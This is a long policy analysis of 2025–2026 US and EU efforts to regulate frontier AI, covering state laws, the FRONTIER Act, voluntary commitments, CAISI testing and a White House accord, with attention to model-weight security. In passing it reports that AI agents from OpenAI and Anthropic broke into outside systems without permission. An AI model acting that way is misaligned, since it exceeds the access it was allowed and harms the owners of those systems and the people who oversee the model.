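New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, whom the industry's super PACs later targeted, sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

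Its early text, published by the New York State Senate, also had a stronger rule on theft. Safety incidents included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights, as long as the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Most bargaining over these amendments happens in private, after the public votes. Companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who reportedly proposed replacing most of the bill with California's text. She signed the act in December 2025 after a compromise. The agreed amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the definitions close to California's.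 They kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the final terms, while asking for a federal law. They did so after Governor Hochul had settled those terms, so their support can't have done much to get the bill through the legislature. If they had endorsed the June text, Hochul would have had less reason to weaken it.

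Illinois then went further than either state by adding independent audits. California's bill had lost its audit requirement in 2025, and less than a year later OpenAI endorsed a bill that required audits.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress had passed no comparable law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to hire a private assessor, called an independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. The assessor would have inspected the developer twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked.

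The draft seems to have relied more on study than on rules for securing model weights. Cybersecurity Dive described a House bill from the same month, apparently this draft, that would have directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the security measures protecting model weights. The bill would also have renewed the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber-attacks.

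In exchange, the draft would freeze state laws about AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) includes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

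OpenAI was friendlier. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the two representatives' work "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support". He praised the direction of their work without committing OpenAI to the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-model part out of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for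 an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must keep a licensed assessor on permanent contract.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do more to secure model weights than California's SB 53. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a developer that hid a theft for a month could owe $30 million. SB 53 would require a report of the same theft only if it led to an injury.

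A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and these would have to address weight security. The official could, for example, require something like RAND's SL3, whereas California lets each developer choose its own security level. Companies would have a reason to lobby over those requirements, much as they did over the 2024 rule on cloud customers. The duty to secure weights covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it would not force open-weight developers to stop publishing their models.

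In the annual audit, an auditor would check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company that promises SL2 and meets it would pass. The permanent assessor would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, and could conclude that a model with dangerous hacking skills needs SL4.

That second judgement depends on a loose standard. The bill treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion. A developer that could plausibly claim $5 billion in benefits would pass, although few members of the public would call the risk acceptable.

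The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the system of private assessors because it uses the industry's specialists, while the government would only license the assessors and intervene if a catastrophe looked imminent. Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill addresses this with rules on such conflicts and the threat of losing a licence. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it.

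The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would have to justify itself at a hearing. Developers that ignored an order could face penalties of $10 million a day. They might still prefer this to the current situation, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process. Anthropic had no such hearing before the Commerce Department's licence demand in June 2026. However, that demand relied on export controls, and officials might argue that the new limits did not apply to those controls.

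In return, states could not impose new rules on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. This limit is much narrower than the freeze in the June draft. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law and receive the incident reports filed under it.

The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, but little momentum. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

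### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill, led by John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based largely on unnamed aides, says the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

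The senators' proposed duty of care is similar to what SB 1047 proposed in 2024. It would make developers answer for the result, whereas SB 53 only requires them to publish a plan and follow it. It is unclear whether the duty would have covered theft, since the senators had published no text by mid-September. They were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Their bill, like the House bills, would override state laws.

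Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the talks. Being supportive carried little risk while the text was not final, because OpenAI could withdraw later if the final wording turned out badly.

| Federal proposal | Security duties | OpenAI's position | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Twice-yearly outside assessments; apparently a federal audit of weight security | Many provisions worthy of support | Sponsors had split off the part on frontier models |
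| FRONTIER Act | A plan to secure weights; federal minimum requirements; theft reports within 72 hours | Supports parts of it | In committee |
| Senate talks | A duty to design against catastrophe; government power to block releases | Most supportive company | No published text |

### OpenAI's change of position

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also said developers should have to monitor their models for misbehaviour and tell any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned but named no federal bill.

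Six days later, Lehane backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act while speaking to lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, but reported that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill. A sponsor could use the statement to defend the audits, but not to show that OpenAI accepted the emergency orders or the daily fines.

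The change looks less sudden as part of a longer series.

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 and says regulation belongs at federal level |
| March 2025 | Proposes a voluntary federal partnership with relief from state laws |
| August 2025 | Asks California to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
| May 2026 | Backs Illinois's approach, including mandatory audits |
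| July 2026 | Supports similar laws in several states but warns them against technical reviews |
| September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four more California bills |

The four California bills are a good test of what an endorsement can do. As Lehane describes them, none would require frontier developers to secure their model weights. SB 813 would set up a process for certifying organisations that assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

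At least three of the four bills OpenAI endorsed became law within days. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 at about the time OpenAI announced its support, and *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the signing to the day before. SB 1119 followed in a package of 13 bills on children's safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A tally of endorsed bills would show at least three wins out of four, but OpenAI announced its support after all four had passed the legislature, too late to affect any vote there and, for two of the bills, probably too late to affect the governor. Earlier private assurances might have helped, but OpenAI's public support mainly shows that companies can endorse bills that are already likely to become law.

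### Explanations of the shift

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills but reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities, citing Astra, its newest model, and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. This explanation fits SB 813 particularly well. In July, Lehane had warned that states should not conduct highly technical reviews better left to federal experts. Eight weeks later, he was supporting a state system for approving the people who conduct them. He said he still preferred a federal system but that California could help start one.

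In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters), Shah (2026) also connected the announcement with incidents that summer in which OpenAI's own agents got into outside systems without permission. Florida was asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Supporting a federal standard lets a company in that position show that it takes the problem seriously, and the company can hope that meeting the standard will satisfy critics who might otherwise demand more. The incidents and the jump in capabilities came so close together that timing alone can't establish which prompted the announcement.

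Neither explains what OpenAI did in May. By then it had already endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois, which surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described this as a backup plan. The industry was failing to get the federal law it wanted, so Lehane meant to win similar laws in enough states to create a national standard in practice, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* is more critical, describing the plan as an attempt to make state rules as favourable to OpenAI as possible.

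The plan also suited the federal bills. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week as the Great American AI Act draft and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. The blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law. OpenAI had helped make those state laws similar to one another, so it would already be familiar with most of what a federal version required.

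Certainty also made the laws attractive. In his July article, Lehane complained that the government was testing new models before it had finished deciding how to test them, and he wanted a "consistent and repeatable approach".

Stanciuc suspects a competitive motive, noting that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. But Lehane's request to Congress does not look like an attempt to burden startups, because it would limit the rules to a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave small developers alone, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers largely do.

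The most likely account combines two of these explanations. OpenAI had been working since at least May towards a national standard built from mild state laws, and the summer's events made it move faster and accept stricter terms. It is hard to judge how sincere OpenAI is, partly because its president, Greg Brockman, was at the same time one of the largest donors to a super PAC that favors light regulation. Support for the full text of a federal bill, including the penalties, would be better evidence of sincerity than support for selected parts.

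### Why Congress had not acted

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI had changed its position very late in the session. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. On 16 September, one day after Lehane's remarks on the FRONTIER Act, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Members were about to go home and campaign.

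Committee approval would not have been enough either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. An AI company's praise gives House leaders little reason to give floor time to a bill the president dislikes.

In September senators also tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which bypasses the calendar but lets any senator block a bill. Lau and colleagues report that Republicans blocked both. One, blocked on 29 September, would have created an AI safety board.

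President Trump was the largest obstacle. That month he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On the day senators blocked the safety board bill, he and several chief executives, including OpenAI's, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. OpenAI had asked Congress for more than voluntary commitments three weeks earlier, but Republican legislators could now answer calls for mandatory rules by pointing to the accord that it and other companies had signed.

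Supporters of federal rules also disagreed about what to pass. The House bill relied on private assessors, while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Democrats who had rejected the June draft over state laws still had to decide whether to accept the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits. OpenAI's general support for "serious proposals" did not help them choose, because the company was encouraging both chambers at once. OpenAI would have helped the sponsors more by saying which text it preferred and that it could accept that text's least attractive clauses.

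The states moved faster because fewer people could stop them. In California, one party controlled the legislature and the governor's office, so once the governor was satisfied, no important opponent was left. Company support there and in New York mainly affected the content of the laws, which became milder as support grew. At the federal level, support from one leading developer swayed neither the president nor the party leaders who controlled the floor, and it is hard to see what OpenAI could have offered those leaders that they wanted more than good relations with Trump.

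Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's party will then control the committees, but the same president will be in office and can veto any bill Congress passes.

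## Voluntary commitments and testing agreements as a step towards law

On 29 September 2026, the day Republican senators blocked a bill to create an AI safety board, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Only the signatories had to agree to it, so it avoided every veto point that stops bills in Congress, but there is no legal penalty for breaking it. Legislators can use a voluntary commitment like this as the first draft of a law or as a reason not to write one.

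### How a promise becomes a duty

A promise usually gains legal force in stages:

1. Several companies agree on a practice, such as limiting which employees can reach model weights.
2. A standards body writes the practice down in enough detail for an outsider to check it.
3. The government starts to buy or test by the written standard, so a company that ignores it may lose contracts.
4. A law cites the standard, as a duty or as a defence for companies that follow it.

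NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014 has since gained some legal force. In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. In 2018 Ohio gave companies that follow it, or a similar standard, a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data, though the state still doesn't require any company to adopt it.

The electricity industry's reliability council, founded in 1968 and now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, wrote standards for keeping the grid running, and companies followed them voluntarily for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress passed a law in 2005 providing for mandatory standards, and since 2007 violations have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The existing standards gave regulators something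 to enforce, but it took the blackout to get the law passed.

Promises can also weaken opposition to a law. A rule that would cost a developer $100 million to meet from scratch might cost only $20 million if the developer already does most of what the rule requires.

But a company can make a promise to prevent a law. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million. Its expected cost is $30 million. If a promise that costs $5 million to keep cuts that chance to 10%, the expected total, including the promise, falls to $15 million. A developer with this aim will prefer a vague promise because it costs less to keep and is harder to prove broken.

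### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models before release to labelling AI-generated images. One was to protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity measures, safeguards against insiders and limits on staff access.

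The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they left out GPT-4. On paper, at least, they were an interim step towards law, since the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

About three months after the voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety test results to the government and explain how they protected the model weights. The order set no minimum level of protection. Trump repealed it in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

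### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what a company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest.

Three indicators covered model weights. A company could earn one point each for its cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to relevant staff.

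| Company | Score on all 30 indicators | Points for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0 of 3 |
| Apple | 13% | 0 of 3 |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% | 17% of possible points |

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. (One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores add up to 17%. The points for Google and Amazon follow from the study's other figures.)

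A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, and it has good reason to withhold details that would help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something without obvious harm, so complete silence is hard to justify on security grounds. Some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them.

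The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, companies promised what they were already doing, much as they endorse bills that are already likely to pass.

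Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the drafting. The White House never defined what would count as keeping the promises and created no way to monitor compliance, so the second stage of the path to law was missing. RAND published its security levels in 2024, but the White House did not add a level to the commitment on model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is sufficient, fit each company's line of business, and let the public verify the result.

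Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did by letting the federal AI Safety Institute test their models.

### The US testing body and its agreements

The Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST after Biden's 2023 order, without a statute of its own. On 29 July 2024, 49 companies and other organisations wrote to the leaders of two congressional committees, asking them to establish it in law. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, along with the National Retail Federation, several universities and safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Google and Anthropic did not sign this letter.

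The signatories argued that a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a voice in developing standards. They also praised NIST for working with the private sector and having no regulatory authority. The companies therefore supported a body that could test their models only with their consent.

Lorenz's findings suggest that such a varied coalition should help a bill through committee. Both committees approved bills to authorise the institute, the Senate's on 31 July and the House's in September. The Senate committee voted only two days after the date on the letter, so the letter may have had little effect there. Neither bill got a floor vote before that Congress ended.

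Without a statute, the next administration could change the institute as it liked. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. But the testing continued. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI renegotiated the institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities.

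CAISI announced agreements with those three further companies on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. A developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

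The agreements rely on "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model even after being told it is dangerous. The testing may be less voluntary in practice than in law, because a developer may hesitate to ignore a warning. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models, and other developers could reasonably expect similar treatment if they released a model despite a warning.

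Outsiders can't easily tell what the companies have agreed to. Trump's executive order of 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. But it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. While the standard is secret, legislators can hardly write it into law, and customers can't require suppliers to meet it.

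CAISI's position has also weakened. The government renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

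A statute might not have prevented all of this, since presidents have a lot of power even over agencies that Congress has authorised. But it could have set CAISI's duties, required it to publish, and made its name and mission harder to change. The companies that signed the 2024 letter were asking for something useful, even if they did so partly because the institute could not regulate them.

### Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator

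In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) with more power than CAISI. Industry would fund it, and its board would include independent directors and company representatives. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it.

The paper proposes moving in stages from voluntary practice to compulsory checks. Each frontier developer would first publish a safety framework that would have to cover the security of unreleased weights. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would confirm to the FARO before each major release that it had. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, developers could also be required to have their models audited against those standards. Google also wrote that it had supported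 state laws requiring frameworks and incident reports.

A FARO could pay market salaries, which federal agencies struggle to match, and its staff could hold security clearances. But the auditors' reports would stay confidential, and a company could address the findings before the auditor finalised the report. It makes sense to withhold weaknesses that a thief could use, but withholding whole reports would leave the public as unable to check companies' promises as Wang and colleagues were in 2025. A public summary of whether each company passed would give thieves very little useful information.

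Google's paper compares the FARO to several industry-funded regulators, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, and the electricity council. Another is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals discredited auditors' self-regulation. All three get their power from a statute. A FARO could start without one, but it could not then bind a developer that refused to join.

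Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in an essay on 14 July. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that he had discussed it with the White House, European officials and competing laboratories, and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya all praised the proposal, most of them calling it "thoughtful". Their praise shows that they liked the aim, but it doesn't commit any of them to fund the body or obey it.

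Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described growing support for the idea but asked whether it was any good. One objection is that companies would decide which problems deserve attention. Google's paper reserves special regulation for national security and public safety risks from frontier models, and leaves everyday uses of AI mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that this helps Google define what counts as an AI problem. The criticism matters less for AI security, because theft of weights and help with cyber-attacks count as serious risks under almost any definition.

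AI executives also offered the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies a shared standards process. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the resulting standards can be enforced. This seems sensible, although companies can't supply the enforcement themselves.

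### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union began with a law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, but a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 does. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants, including the main developers, could comment on successive drafts.

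Signing is optional, but the Act binds developers either way. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses has to show this by other means and can expect more questions. Breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €100 billion, that is €3 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the Act, the European Commission could impose these fines from August 2026.

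The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers the protection of weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

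Companies that took part in the drafting had a say over details, as they would with an American agency rule. The third draft, from March 2025, set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. Under the final text, each developer instead states which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The required security may be close to SL3, but an auditor now has to judge each company's own goal instead of comparing every company with one published level. The public record doesn't show whether companies asked for that change.

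The code is stricter than SB 53 on reporting theft. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the copying of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Companies that had fought similar duties in California signed the code. They had less to gain from refusing, because the Act already required them to report serious incidents whether or not they signed.

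### The accord of September 2026

No law backs the American accord. Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign.

The text is one page long and describes four layers of control, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company is to:

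1. set up robust internal controls on its models;
2. have an internal team check the controls;
3. hire an independent external auditor to do the same;
4. create a committee of its board to review both sets of findings.

The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies also said they would try to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had done this that summer. The aim mainly concerns models' own behaviour, and news accounts of the accord mention no promise to protect model weights from theft. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control works without examining who can copy the model.

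Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text also states it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. This is weaker than the 2023 wording, in which companies presented their promises as lasting until regulation arrived, because the accord only raises the possibility of regulation, with no date or condition.

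The signatories and the White House also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei called it "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as though the job were done. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

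Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them.

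Both sides had reasons to want a quick, visible agreement. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and The Straits Times cites a poll from that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

### What has happened since the accord

In October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, had warned in September against giving AI companies an antitrust exemption. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

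The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks and began planning a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and hacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders told companies late notification "will not be tolerated", but that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may also let industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Something like Google's plan could therefore still emerge from the accord.

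On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
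| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, including 31 December for each company to have an auditor. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so six auditors could approve six different levels of control. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor for models that enter systems in unexpected ways, which again leaves out theft.

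### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

Safety frameworks are the best American example of an AI promise that became law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum then wrote technical reports on how to implement them. California made publication compulsory for large developers in September 2025, and New York followed. Companies could accept these laws partly because they were already doing most of what the laws required.

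But the laws also have the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. In California, a developer still chooses its own level of security. The 2023 promise to protect model weights would cost more to keep, and progress on it has been slower. From January 2027, three and a half years after the promise, Illinois will require large developers to protect their weights, but no federal law requires this. Practices seem to become law more easily when companies have already adopted them than when they have only promised to.

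These examples don't prove that promises cause laws. Legislators might have required frameworks anyway, since the idea was widely discussed. The same frightening incidents can also prompt both a promise and a bill. For the electricity council and the accounting board, a public failure came after self-regulation and before the binding law.

Showing that promises delay laws is even harder, because nobody can observe the law that Congress would otherwise have passed. The accord, though a plausible example, probably reflected Trump's opposition to regulation more than it caused any bill to fail in September. By the middle of that month, hopes of a federal AI safety law before the elections had largely faded, and Trump was already dismissing safety warnings. The accord may do more to delay a law in 2027, when opponents of a bill can ask Congress to wait for the auditors' first reports.

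So far, the accord hasn't stopped legislators from proposing binding rules. By early December, three bills proposed that a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and that the government have the power to block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One is a revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, voluntary testing has given Congress a working example to copy, even though the administration that built it prefers not to regulate.

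The testing agreements probably offer more to a future law than the accord does. Officials have gained experience from over 40 evaluations, and the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set binding limits on developers. But CAISI can pass on that experience only if its staff stay and it resumes publishing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's most consequential outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a secret testing framework and to audits whose results only the company and the government see.

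## What support costs and how advocates can seek it

A developer that can satisfy the White House by signing a voluntary accord has little need to back a binding law, so legislators who want its support usually have to offer something in return. Advocates then have to decide which offers would still leave a law worth passing.

### The usual requests

Most of what companies ask for falls into five groups. The wording decides whether a concession costs a little security or most of it.

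| Request | Example | Costs little if | Costs a lot if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million | The companies left out have no dangerous models | A small company trains one |
| Carve-out | The GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted cloud operators | Exempt companies meet an equally strict standard | The exemption covers most of the market |
| Liability protection | The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber-attacks | A company gets it only for doing something useful | It also covers carelessness |
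| Delay | A draft of SB 53 that put off audits until 2030 | Companies need the time to build the defences | The next government can cancel the duty before it starts |
| Preemption | The FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws | A federal duty of equal strength replaces the state one | It overrides more than it replaces |

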